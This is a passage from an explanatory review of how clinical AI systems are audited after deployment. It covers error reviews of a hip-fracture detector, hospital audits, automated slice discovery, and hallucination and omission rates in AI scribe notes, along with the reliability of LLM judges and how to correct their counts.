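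For the risk analysis, the auditors scored severity and likelihood but not detection. Staff could not easily have noticed most of the failures in the existing workflow, so the detection scores would have been nearly identical. The auditors also assembled the test data, the model, its design documents and saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an x-ray that most influenced the system's answer.

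On the 400 Adelaide x-rays, half of them with a fracture, the system had a higher AUC than the five radiologists. At its operating point of 0.62, it missed nine fractures and raised one false alarm, for a sensitivity of 95.5% and a specificity of 99.5%. None of the 13 doctors tested did better on either measure. The scoring was somewhat hard on the doctors, because only "definitely fracture" counted as a positive. When the researchers also counted doubtful answers as positive, the doctors' AUC rose from 0.969 to 0.985.

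#### The threshold at a second hospital

The first serious problem was that the operating point shifted on the Stanford x-rays, 40 with a fracture and 41 without. With the threshold chosen in Adelaide, sensitivity fell from 95.5% to 75.0%. The system missed 10 of the 40 fractures at Stanford, compared with 9 of 200 in Adelaide. The Stanford sample is small, but the 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from 60% to 86%, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole fall. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues judged that the system would be clinically unusable there without a new threshold.

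The system still ranked the x-rays well, but it gave fractures lower scores at Stanford, and a quarter of the fractures fell below the threshold. Lowering the threshold to 0.0001 restored the sensitivity to 97.4%, with a specificity of 87.8%. The researchers chose and tested that threshold on the same 81 x-rays, so a hospital would have to confirm it on new cases before relying on it.

#### Planned subgroups and the review of every error

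The auditors next compared the system with the radiologists in subgroups they had chosen in advance. They had no data on race or ethnicity, but they could divide the patients by age and sex, and a radiologist had labelled the fractures by location, how far the bone had moved and whether it had broken into several pieces. They found nothing obviously wrong. The system's AUC was slightly lower for patients over 80, at 0.988, but the radiologists also did slightly worse on them. The radiologists scored higher than the system in only one planned subgroup, subtle fractures, with an AUC of 0.982 against 0.964, and there were only nine of these fractures.

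A radiologist then looked at all ten errors from the Adelaide test and noticed that several involved abnormal bones or joints. The auditors searched all 400 x-rays for such cases and found six, with either Paget's disease or a severe deformity of the head of the thigh bone. The system had missed fractures in two of them and raised its only false alarm on a third. Its error rate on these six was therefore 50%, compared with 2.5% for the whole set and 1.8% for the other 394 x-rays. No planned subgroup would have revealed this, because nobody had thought to label abnormal bones.

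Six cases are enough to justify further investigation. If the ten errors had fallen at random among the 400 x-rays, the chance of three or more landing in a particular group of six would be about 1 in 4,600. This figure overstates the evidence because the auditors defined the group after seeing the errors. The 95% interval for the group's error rate runs from 19% to 81%, so these bones may be a moderate or severe problem for the system. The auditors also cannot tell from six cases whether Paget's disease and deformities are equally difficult, or whether the same pattern would appear at another hospital.

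Oakden-Rayner and colleagues anticipated the objection that such small numbers are unreliable. They replied that the audit is meant to discover possible sources of poor performance, not to prove a statistically robust effect. That is a fair reason to look at six cases, but a decision to stop using the system on certain patients needs stronger evidence. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend confirming such findings in a larger sample. For this system, they propose watching for false alarms on deformed hips and excluding those patients if the problem proves real. The Adelaide team had a larger set of 4,577 x-rays that probably contained more abnormal bones, but it looked for them only in the set of 400.

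The review also found one strange error, in which the system missed a fracture that a person would easily have seen, with the broken pieces well apart. The saliency maps suggested a possible reason. The system seemed to concentrate on Shenton's line, a smooth curve along the inner edge of the hip that doctors also use, and often ignored breaks on the outer edge. In this x-ray, the displaced bone happened to form a similar curve. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues caution that one error proves little and that saliency maps can mislead.

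The example shows that an audit can find important faults in a system that outperforms specialists. Oakden-Rayner helped to build the system, carried out the audit and was a joint senior author of the audit framework, so the example does not show how well other people could use the method.

### Later audits in hospitals

The first planned test by a hospital was in Birmingham. Kale, Liu and Denniston (2022) published a protocol for auditing DERM, a commercial system that the city's university hospitals already used to sort patients with suspected skin cancer. They planned to follow the five steps and then interview the people involved about whether the audit helped them detect and report safety problems. The protocol contained no results, and the team does not appear to have published the interviews since.

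The same hospital group also audited ChestLink, a product from the Lithuanian company Oxipit that writes reports on chest x-rays without a radiologist when it is highly confident that they are normal. In *Sonam Vadera*, a profile for a fellowship in clinical AI, Vadera describes preparing the failure mode and effects analysis and then reviewing, one at a time, the x-rays on which ChestLink and the original human report disagreed. The hospital used old x-rays, so the audit put no patients at risk.

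AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting*, a notice of a conference talk in December 2024, gives results for 82,761 x-rays. Software sorted the original reports into normal and abnormal. The AI, ChestLink, confidently reported 9,821 x-rays as normal, but the original reports described an abnormality in 426 of them (4.3%). Only 15 of these disagreements, or 0.15% of the 9,821 x-rays, were clinically significant.

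A larger part of the same project shows how much the measured error rate can depend on the ground truth. In *Dr. Aditya Kale*, an interview on Oxipit's website, the leader of the Birmingham audits says that the disagreement rate was 4% across about 140,000 x-rays but fell to 1% after a consultant radiologist reviewed the scans. The review therefore eliminated about three quarters of the apparent errors. Counting disagreements without it would have greatly overestimated the number of abnormalities that ChestLink missed.

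Reviewing only the disagreements saves a lot of work, but it misses any error that ChestLink and the original radiologist share. If both overlooked the same tumour, their reports would agree and nobody would look at the x-ray again. Later scans or diagnoses could reveal some of these cases, and Kale recommends that researchers use old records to check what happened to patients afterwards. Kale also thought the results were too preliminary for full deployment and wanted to run ChestLink in shadow mode first, with the system processing new x-rays while staff continue to report them as usual.

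The right answers are harder to establish when the audited system is in live use. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (2026) covers the first three months of AI use at an NHS trust, beginning in November 2024. The system assessed 1,230 suspicious skin lesions, and 274 (22%) led to a discharge before a dermatologist had seen the patient in person. A missed cancer in that group might be discovered only if the patient returned.

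Only 16 of the 1,230 lesions came from patients recorded as Asian and 4 from patients recorded as African, while ethnicity was unknown for 195. With groups this small, a hospital would have to pool its data with other hospitals to learn whether the system works equally well across ethnic groups.

Other recent audits are much smaller. For *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity* (2026), one radiologist reviewed 100 AI-written chest x-ray reports, and the paper treats the resulting failure types as hypotheses. Reporting guidelines for clinical trials of AI require an analysis of errors, but it is unclear how many trials include a thorough one. *Detecting Algorithmic Errors and Patient Harms for AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2024) sets out a plan to count the randomised trials that report subgroup tests and exploratory error reviews.

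None of these projects had two teams audit the same AI system independently, although this kind of test exposed the disagreement over antibiotics in 2009. None of them compared hospitals that carry out audits with hospitals that do not. The published cases show that audits can uncover faults and correct misleading error counts, but they do not show how many faults a typical audit misses or how much harm it prevents.

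Staffing is another obstacle. An auditor needs clinical, statistical and computing skills that medical schools do not usually teach together. Liu and colleagues left open who should do the work, but they favour a joint effort by developers and hospitals. In *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices*, the UK's Royal College of Radiologists advises hospitals to make one named person responsible for checking AI after deployment, with support from clinical, engineering and informatics staff. It also encourages departments to share their audit methods. Money may be harder to arrange, since Kale says even the Birmingham team struggled to find the funding and staff for a robust benchmarking study.

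## Can software find the failing subgroups by itself?

The radiologist who audited the Adelaide hip system had only ten errors to read. A system with a 5% error rate would make 1,000 errors on 20,000 x-rays, and few reviewers could remember that many while looking for a pattern. Slice discovery is the automated search for subgroups on which a system makes unusually many errors.

One approach is to search combinations of recorded attributes, such as age, sex and scanner type, for failing subgroups. This can find combinations that nobody thought to check, but only among the attributes that were recorded. The other approach is clustering, which groups cases that look alike. It can reveal a hidden subgroup, but someone then has to work out what its cases have in common.

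### Searching recorded attributes

Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, describe a method that starts from a table with one row per case, listing its attributes and whether the system got it wrong. SliceLine first divides numeric attributes such as age into ranges, so that a short list of conditions ("female" and "over 80") defines each group. It then gives each group a score:

$$\text{score} = \alpha\left(\frac{e_g}{E} - 1\right) - (1-\alpha)\left(\frac{n}{n_g} - 1\right)$$

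where $e_g$ is the error rate in the group, $E$ is the overall error rate, $n$ is the number of cases and $n_g$ is the number in the group. The first part rewards a high error rate, the second penalises a small group, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. The whole test set scores zero, and SliceLine reports only groups that score higher.

In the invented hip example, the overall error rate was 5.5% on 1,000 x-rays, and the system got half of the ten Paget's x-rays wrong. Suppose that it also has an error rate of 8% on 300 x-rays of patients over 80. At $\alpha$ = 0.95, the usual setting in Sagadeeva and Boehm's experiments, the scores are:

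- Paget's disease: 0.95 × (50/5.5 − 1) − 0.05 × (1,000/10 − 1) ≈ 2.7
- over 80: 0.95 × (8/5.5 − 1) − 0.05 × (1,000/300 − 1) ≈ 0.3

Lowering $\alpha$ to 0.9 changes the scores to −2.6 and 0.2, so the Paget's group drops off the list. At 0.5, the default in the published algorithm, no group can score above zero. For example, a group with a hundredth of the cases can have at most a hundred times the average error rate, and the penalty for its size would cancel that out.

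SliceLine also skips groups below a minimum size, by default 32 cases or 1% of the test set, whichever is larger. It would therefore skip a group of ten Paget's x-rays, whatever its score. In a test set of 10,000 x-rays, a group of 100 from Paget's patients would just meet the minimum.

SliceLine avoids checking every combination by starting with single conditions and building up to pairs, triples and so on. Adding a condition can only remove cases, so a combination cannot contain more cases or more errors than any of the groups it came from. This puts an upper limit on its score, and SliceLine discards every combination whose limit is too low for the list of worst groups. A cluster of computers took under 45 minutes to search combinations of up to six conditions in a table with 192 million rows.

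An earlier method, Slice Finder, is designed to favor simple groups. In *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018) tried it on a model that uses census data to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. The model's average loss, a penalty that is largest for confident mistakes, was 0.22 for women, 0.41 for men and 0.56 for people with a doctorate. Slice Finder tests whether each difference is statistically significant, corrects for the number of tests, and does not divide a group further once it qualifies.

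Sagadeeva and Boehm object that this can hide the worst groups. If patients over 80 qualified, for example, Slice Finder would not separately examine patients over 80 with Paget's disease. But SliceLine has no built-in correction for multiple tests and relies instead on its minimum group size and on people inspecting the results. With only a few hundred test cases, the groups it lists are better treated as suspicions to check on new data.

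### Grouping cases that look alike

The best-known method of this kind is Domino (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022). It needs a set of cases with their correct answers and the system's predictions, but no access to the system's internal workings, so a hospital could use it on a commercial product.

Domino first turns each case into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar cases. It uses models such as CLIP, which learned from images paired with text and places both in the same space. A picture of a chest drain should therefore be close to the words "chest drain".

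Next, Domino sorts the cases into groups with a mixture model, which treats each group as a cloud of points in that space. It chooses the groups that maximise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sum_{j=1}^{k} P(S_j)\, P(z_i \mid S_j)\, P(y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}\, P(\hat y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

where $S_j$ is one of $k$ groups, and case $i$ has embedding $z_i$, correct answer $y_i$ and prediction $\hat y_i$. The term with $z_i$ favours groups of cases that look alike. The last two terms favour groups whose members share the same correct answer and the same prediction, such as pneumothoraces that the system missed.

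The setting $\gamma$ determines how much errors count relative to appearance. Suppose two groups of equal size contain only real pneumothoraces, and the system misses 80% of them in the first group and 10% in the second. A missed pneumothorax that looks equally typical of both groups is eight times as likely to be assigned to the first as to the second when $\gamma$ is 1, and 64 times as likely when $\gamma$ is 2. When $\gamma$ is 0, errors have no effect, so the two groups are equally likely.

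Finally, Domino describes each group with a phrase. It averages the embeddings of the group's members and subtracts the average embedding of their most common class, so that "pneumothorax" itself does not dominate the description. It then returns the phrase closest to the result from a long list of candidates.

Spotlight, a slightly older method (d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues, *The Spotlight*, 2021), searches the system's internal representation for the region with the highest average loss instead of dividing up the whole test set. The region must have a minimum size, typically 2% of the cases for images, because otherwise it would shrink to a few extreme errors. The software then discounts the cases it has found and searches again. In a program that rated Amazon reviews as positive or negative, the first region contained reviews in Spanish, which the program consistently called negative because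 it had been trained only on English. On chest x-rays, the results were more ambiguous.

### How often do these methods find a planted subgroup?

Nobody has a complete list of the subgroups on which a real system fails, so researchers plant failures and count how many a method recovers. Eyuboglu and colleagues created 1,235 such tests from photographs, chest x-rays and recordings of brain activity. They made some subgroups rare in the training data, gave others wrong labels, and built misleading correlations into others. They trained a real model on the altered data for some tests and simulated the predictions for the rest, so that errors outside the planted subgroup were random in the simulated tests.

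Each method's score was its precision at 10, the share of the ten most typical cases in a discovered group that really belong to the planted subgroup. Domino identified the planted subgroup in 36% of the tests, and earlier methods did so in no more than 23%. On photographs, the phrase Domino ranked first as a description of the group was the subgroup's name or a synonym in 35% of tests with rare subgroups, 41% with misleading correlates and 39% with wrong labels.

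Domino did less well on failures caused by misleading correlates, such as chest drains. On photographs, its grouping method did worse than a simple baseline that only sorts cases into false alarms, misses, correct positives and correct negatives. This is probably because most of the patients missed by a system that relies on drains don't have one, so a list of misses is already a fairly pure group.

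These tests are also easier than real use, because the score counts only the discovered group that best matches the planted subgroup, and a hospital would not know which group that was. Precision at 10 doesn't show how much of the subgroup a method found. *GH-ESD* (2025) explains that researchers rarely report this share because a method may split one true subgroup in two or merge two into one, so the result depends on the rule for matching discovered groups to true ones.

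### Do people draw the right conclusions from the groups?

A discovered group is useful only if someone can correctly say what is wrong. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues tested this with 15 computer science students and a system that recognises objects in everyday photographs. They used 20 groups from Domino, 20 from a similar method called PlaneSpot and, as a baseline, 20 random samples of the system's errors. Each group contained photographs of one type of object, such as giraffes or trains.

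Each student saw 12 groups without knowing which method had produced them. For each group, they looked at 20 photographs and described a type of image on which the system did badly. Three students saw each group, which gave 180 hypotheses. The researchers then collected up to 40 photographs matching each description and ran the system on them. They counted a hypothesis as correct if accuracy on these photographs was at least 20 percentage points lower than for that type of object in general. They found enough matching photographs, at least 15, for 136 of the hypotheses.

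| Source of the groups | Correct hypotheses | Average number of the 20 photographs that fitted the description |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Domino led to significantly more correct hypotheses than random errors did, but PlaneSpot's advantage was not statistically significant. With both methods, significantly more photographs fitted the description than with random errors. All three students gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot, and they gave three different descriptions for 30% of the groups.

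Groups that were easy to describe were no more likely to lead to correct hypotheses. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs fitted the description, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, about the same as the 61% for all groups from the two methods. Johnson and colleagues think this is because the methods pick out errors. Suppose the system misses 30% of giraffes, whether or not they are behind fences. The software could still return 20 missed giraffes behind fences, and anyone looking at them would conclude that fences cause the errors. The remedy is to measure the error rate on new cases that fit the description, including those the system gets right.

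The study suggests that looking through a random sample of errors, as an auditor might, often produces a convincing but wrong explanation. It was small and used everyday photographs, so it does not show how radiologists would do with x-rays.

### Chest drains and the gap between men and women

*Slicing Through Bias* used slice discovery to investigate why systems that read chest x-rays performed differently for men and women, even after training on equal numbers of each. An earlier team had dismissed breast shadows as the cause.

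The researchers trained systems to detect pneumothorax on two public collections, CXR-14 and CheXpert. They grouped the x-rays by each system's internal representation, keeping those with and without a pneumothorax apart. They then ranked the groups by Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for pneumothorax, 0 for none). The best and worst groups differed in how many patients had chest drains, which suggested that the systems were using drains as a shortcut. They did give higher probabilities to x-rays with a drain, for both sexes and whether or not there was a pneumothorax.

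Men and women also had drains at different rates. In CXR-14, 49.5% of men with a pneumothorax had a drain, against 42.8% of women. In CheXpert, the rates were almost equal for patients with a pneumothorax, but among those without one, 23.0% of men and 14.7% of women had a drain. A system that looks for drains will therefore make different numbers of mistakes for each sex. On CheXpert test sets with the natural mix of drains, the gap in AUC between the sexes was significant (p < 0.001). When the researchers chose test sets in which equal shares of men and women had drains, the gap was not significant (p > 0.1).

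This is good evidence that drains caused much of the gap, although a non-significant result doesn't prove that the gap disappeared. The groups also differed in what other diseases the patients had. The drain labels came partly from people without medical training, and labels can vary a great deal. For example, Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues counted drains in 80% of the pneumothoraces in their CXR-14 test set.

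The software only rediscovered the known drain shortcut, and people made the connection with sex. For atelectasis, however, the method led the researchers to a shortcut they had not seen reported before. They noticed heart monitor wires while looking through the best and worst groups of patients with and without atelectasis, and labelled 100 x-rays from each of the four groups to check. Among patients without atelectasis, 95% of x-rays in the worst group showed wires, compared with 10% in the best. Among patients with atelectasis, the figures were 50% in the worst group and 99% in the best. The system seemed to use the wires as a sign of the disease. The check took only 400 new labels because the software had narrowed down where to look.

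### Newer methods and language models

Language models can supply attributes that a dataset lacks. In *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024), the user describes a suspected subgroup in ordinary words, and a language model marks the cases that fit. *HiBug2* (2025) searches for combinations of tags on images, such as a white object and a sitting pose. In one experiment, fixing the system's errors on one combination also improved its accuracy on overlapping ones, so a long list of failing groups may come from a few faults.

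A language model can also propose the subgroups. In one method tested in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025), GPT-4o receives all the questions another model got wrong and describes what they have in common. In another method, it also receives the questions the model got right and describes how the two sets differ. The comparison matters because a property that all the errors share may be just as common among the correct answers.

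The largest improvement in recovering planted subgroups comes from *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026), which needs a special type of model called a concept bottleneck model. These models first predict named concepts, such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry", and then work out the answer from those. CB-SLICE finds the concepts that most affect the wrong answers, groups the errors by those concepts and uses them to describe each group. The table gives the average precision at 10 on four small benchmarks, each with two planted subgroups.

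| Benchmark | Planted subgroups | Domino | HiBug2 | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Land birds on water; water birds on land | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| CelebA | Blond men; women with heavy make-up | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| MetaShift | Cats outdoors; dogs indoors | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| MNIST-Sum | Pairs of 1s that are not red; pairs of 2s | 0.41 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

These figures are not comparable with Domino's 36%, which is the share of 1,235 more varied tests that Domino passed. CB-SLICE also had an advantage, because the model had already learned from labels the properties that defined the planted subgroups, such as the background behind a bird. It would not have that advantage with an unlabelled property, like the abnormal bones in Adelaide.

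*Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) provides a closer comparison. Its method, which does not need a special type of model, beat older methods on a public collection of 886 tests with the same three kinds of planted failure as Domino's. *LADDER* (2024), which uses language to help find subgroups, reports a particularly clear advantage over earlier methods on medical images. Neither result shows that people would draw more accurate conclusions from the groups.

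Bissoto and colleagues tried slice discovery on real medical data with no planted subgroups, using the system for enlarged hearts described earlier. They simplified Domino by leaving the correct answers out of its objective, so it could sort live x-rays into groups before anyone knew the diagnosis. Measuring the error rate in each group would still require the diagnoses.

The researchers described each group by finding recorded attributes that were more common inside it than outside. In one group, associated with men with a high body mass index, the system detected only about 10% of enlarged hearts. Another group on which the system performed poorly contained many patients with pacemakers. Retraining the system to do better on that group raised its balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, from 70.0% to 73.2% on x-rays labelled for pacemakers. Only 200 x-rays had these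 labels, so the gain could be due to chance.

Other groups remained unexplained. Two had the same description, "support devices, unknown", but the system's sensitivity was 39% in one and 15% in the other. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) argues more generally that groups found this way may mean little to a doctor. The groups also depend on the embedding. When Bissoto and colleagues replaced CLIP with a version trained on biomedical data, several groups became associated with lung disease and one with old age, but the association with body mass index disappeared.

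They suggest that a hospital could send patients in a poorly served group to a specialist even if nobody can say what those patients have in common. The software would then have to keep sorting new patients into the right groups as scanners and patients change. Their test x-rays came from the same collection as the training data, so the test does not show whether the software can do this.

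## How are errors analysed when the system writes text?

The methods described so far sort a system's answers into right and wrong. That works for "fracture" or "no fracture" but not for a page of text. Two doctors can summarise the same consultation in different words and both be right, so there is no single correct note to compare with. A note can also contain several errors at once, such as a wrong dose and an invented symptom.

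Omissions are even harder to detect, because nothing in the output shows that something is missing. If a patient mentions a penicillin allergy and the note leaves it out, the note still reads well. A reviewer can find the omission only by comparing the note with a recording or transcript of the consultation.

### From a sample of notes to a list of failure modes

Reviewers first draw a sample of outputs and collect the source for each. A random sample shows how common errors are. A sample weighted towards high-risk cases finds more of the rare, dangerous errors, but its error rate does not apply to ordinary cases. In *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) therefore advise reporting results from the two samples separately.

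Next, experts compare each output with its source and describe any errors in their own words. A fixed checklist would limit them to errors that someone had already thought of. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports an error that fitted no published category, found in a test of AI scribes, which draft the doctor's note from the audio of a consultation. In one consultation, the clinician proposed a thumb splint, immediately withdrew the suggestion and chose a wrist brace. Notes from two of the three products recorded the thumb splint as applied. These notes presented a withdrawn proposal as the final decision, which differs from inventing a treatment the clinician never mentioned.

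The reviewers then group similar comments into a taxonomy, a set of named error types. A common one covers omissions, additions, wrong content, and text that is irrelevant or in the wrong place. Researchers usually call a statement with no basis in the source a hallucination. More specific types are useful when they help identify what to fix. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation* found 19 hallucinations at a Japanese hospital, 12 of which belonged to a type consisting mainly of old measurements presented as current. The first place to look for the cause is the step that selects measurements from the patient's record.

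Reviewers also grade how much harm each error could do. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) used a scale from 0 to 5. An irrelevant detail, such as the patient's ability to use a computer, scored 1. Reporting an electrocardiogram as an echocardiogram scored 2, and an instruction to start aspirin that was never part of the plan scored 4. Like the scores in failure mode and effects analysis, these grades only rank harms, and averaging them can hide the worst errors. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025), the mean harm score was only 0.57 out of 7, but three errors could have caused permanent harm or worse.

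### Measuring agreement between reviewers

Before counting anything, the team checks whether two reviewers would give the same answer. The raw share of agreement is misleading when errors are rare, because two people who pass almost everything will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance.

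Suppose two doctors each read the same 100 notes and mark those with a serious error. They both flag 10 notes, both pass 80, and each flags 5 that the other passes, so they agree on 90%. Each doctor flags 15% of the notes, so the chance agreement is 0.15² + 0.85² = 74.5%. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.745)/(1 − 0.745), or about 0.61. Now suppose they both pass 90 notes and each flags 5 that the other passes, so they never flag the same note. They still agree on 90%, but chance agreement is 0.05² + 0.95² = 90.5% and kappa is about −0.05.

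Written definitions can greatly improve agreement between graders. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that two language models grading the clinical importance of the same details reached a kappa of only 0.18. With explicit written grading rules, two models reached 0.66, although this was a different pair grading more items.

Experts will still disagree on some ratings. According to *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, two physicians' ratings commonly diverge by 30–40% or more. Abou Mrad and colleagues suggest handling disagreements according to the type of question. If reviewers disagree about whether a note kept the instruction to seek emergency care, one of them has made a mistake, and the team should settle it. Good doctors can differ on whether a note is complete enough, so the report should show the range of their answers.

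### What 50 doctors found in 450 notes

For *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025), Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues recruited 50 doctors to check notes written by GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023. The researchers ran 18 experiments with different instructions (prompts) and workflows. Each experiment produced notes from 25 transcripts of primary care consultations, 450 notes in total.

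Two doctors compared each note with the transcript, sentence by sentence. They marked sentences in the note that the transcript did not support as hallucinations, and clinically relevant sentences in the transcript that were missing from the note as omissions. A senior clinician settled disagreements. An error was major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

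| | Sentences checked | Errors | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 12,999 in the notes | 191 (1.47%) | 84 (44% of errors) |
| Omissions | 49,590 in the transcripts | 1,712 (3.45%) | 286 (16.7% of errors) |

Asgari and colleagues stress that hallucinations were more likely than omissions to be major. But omissions were so much more common that major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one. Part of that difference may come from the method, since a patient can take several sentences to convey one fact, and leaving out that fact could then count as several omissions.

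The rate of 1.47% looks low because it is a rate per sentence. The notes averaged 29 sentences, so if hallucinations were spread randomly across sentences, about 35% of notes would contain at least one. In Kornblith's study, which counted whole summaries, 42% of those GPT-4 wrote about emergency visits contained hallucinations. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites published hallucination rates in medical summaries ranging from 1.47% to 61.6%. Some of that variation must come from differences in what researchers counted.

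Revising the prompt reduced the errors. In one revision, the researchers told GPT-4 to record important negative findings, such as the absence of fever, and to write "unknown" for anything the transcript did not mention. Across 25 notes, major omissions fell from 24 to 10 and major hallucinations from 4 to 1. In a separate series of prompts for structured notes, major omissions fell from 61 to 0. But when the researchers had the model extract a list of facts before writing the note, major hallucinations rose from 4 to 25 and major omissions from 24 to 47.

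The largest of these changes are unlikely to be due to chance, but the fall from 4 to 1 could be. Five errors divided at random between two prompts would split at least that unevenly more than a third of the time. The team also kept revising its prompts after seeing the results, so the best ones need testing on new consultations. The researchers had an interest in the outcome because the starting prompts came from their own product. They conclude that their best prompts produced fewer errors than doctors do, citing an earlier study that found one error and four omissions per human-written note. That study used different reviewers and a different definition of an error, and changing the definition can change the count severalfold.

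### Commercial scribes in clinics and in tests

Taylor and colleagues studied a scribe in live use at the University of California, Davis. In July and August 2024, 31 physicians used it to draft 7,545 notes and rated 356 of them from their own clinics. They reported omissions in 18% of the rated notes and hallucinations in 11.5%. In 5.3%, they found an error that posed a risk of serious harm if left uncorrected. The survey took a median of 38 seconds to fill in, so a hospital could repeat it regularly. But the physicians were volunteers working mostly from memory, and could have forgotten the same details the scribe left out. Among 960 notes with editing data, 15% went into the record unchanged.

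*One note in three* tested more recent products, mostly in August 2026. Fox and colleagues ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and obtained 565 notes. None of the consultations involved real patients; many were recordings of clinicians with actors, and the researchers wrote 40 themselves.

A language model searched the notes in twelve passes and flagged 13,678 possible errors. The researchers kept the 5,898 that the model rated as more important. Two models from different developers then tried to refute each one, and a third settled disagreements. This left 618 confirmed findings, and 31.3% of the notes contained at least one. Excluding invented names, sexes and dates, which a linked patient record might have supplied, lowers the share to 24.8%.

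The largest group of errors concerned allergies and medication. In one consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, but the note recorded a definite allergy to aspirin. That could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack. Two of the scribes also recorded physical examinations in their notes of telephone consultations.

Fox and colleagues repeated the last step on 115 of the notes to see how much the count depended on the reviewers. Under the lenient instruction, the model had to keep any error that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before signing.

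| Reviewer and instruction | Candidate errors confirmed | Notes with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter model, told to refute if possible | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| Other model, told to refute if possible | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Stricter model, lenient instruction | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The notes were the same each time, so the figure of one note in three depends on the reviewing standard as much as on the scribes. Doctors may be closer to the lenient standard. Two clinicians, one of them independent of the study, reviewed 33 confirmed findings and 13 rejected candidates without knowing which were which. They accepted 32 of the confirmed findings and all 13 rejected candidates. Either the strict standard discarded real errors, or clinicians tend to accept an error once someone points it out. A hospital comparing two scribes should therefore use the same reviewers and instructions for both.

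### Can a language model do the reviewing?

A model judge is a language model that grades another system's outputs. It typically receives the source, the output and a rubric, sometimes with a few graded examples, and returns a verdict or score. Its main attraction is that it can grade large numbers of outputs. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite one vendor whose AI scribe drafts notes for more than a million consultations a week, far more than doctors could check.

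*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, written mostly by Google employees, recommends combining AI judges with exam-style questions and expert review. Exam-style questions with fixed answers are the easiest to repeat but the least like real use, so they serve as a first check of medical knowledge. Judges then score large numbers of free-text answers. Expert review is the slowest and most realistic method. Experts provide the ground truth for checking the judge and review ambiguous or high-risk cases. The paper also warns that judges tend to give higher scores to long answers and to text from their own model, and describes a judge from a different model family as preferable. The paper is a proposal and does not test whether the combination catches more failures than any one method.

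To validate a judge, several clinicians apply the same rubric to the same outputs without seeing its verdicts or one another's. Abou Mrad and colleagues use an invented example to show why overall agreement is not enough. Of 100 notes, 5 are unsafe. One judge passes everything, and another catches all 5 unsafe notes but also flags 5 safe ones. Both agree with the clinicians on 95 notes, but kappa is 0 for the first judge and 0.64 for the second. In a real evaluation of a paediatric system that Abou Mrad and colleagues cite, judges agreed with physicians on a graded safety scale but, when asked simply to pass or fail each answer, passed 89–100% of those that physicians considered unsafe. They also cite a review of 49 healthcare studies that used judges, 13 of which had no validation by human experts.

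LLM judges are particularly weak at detecting omissions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox and colleagues built pairs of notes that were identical except for one error, which was a removed fact in 293 pairs and an added or altered fact in 202. They tested eight judge designs, varying the instruction, the form of the answer and the number of times they asked. The judges scored the faulty note below the correct one in 79–94% of pairs with added or altered facts, but in only 50–63% of pairs with omissions. Ties counted as half, and guessing would give 50%.

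In real use, a model judging a note has no correct version to compare it with. Of the designs that kept false alarms at or below 10%, the best flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the complete ones, a difference too small to be useful. Fox and colleagues think the open question "is anything missing?" gives a model nothing definite to check.

Results improved when the judge listed the facts in the transcript and looked for each one in the note. One such prompt caught 36.9% of the notes with an omission and raised false alarms on 6.2% of the complete ones. A slower, multi-step version caught 24.6%, with 2.7% false alarms, and could identify the missing fact. Both missed most omissions, especially when another part of the note repeated the fact. In Asgari and colleagues' study, listing facts first made GPT-4 worse at writing notes, so a technique that helps with checking may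 not help with writing.

### Correcting a judge's count

A team can correct an estimated failure rate for the judge's mistakes if it knows how often the judge makes them. Here, sensitivity is the share of faulty notes that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of sound notes that it passes. The notes it flags are a mixture of faulty ones it caught and sound ones it flagged by mistake:

$$p = \theta \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-\theta)(1-\text{specificity})$$

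where $p$ is the share of all notes that the judge flags and $\theta$ is the true share of faulty notes. Solving for $\theta$ gives the Rogan–Gladen formula, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to correct for imperfect medical tests:

$$\theta = \frac{p + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Suppose that a hospital runs the fact-listing prompt on 2,000 notes and it flags 240 of them, or 12%. With a sensitivity of 36.9% and a specificity of 93.8%, the estimated share of notes with an omission is

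$$\frac{0.12 + 0.938 - 1}{0.369 + 0.938 - 1} = \frac{0.058}{0.307} \approx 18.9\%$$

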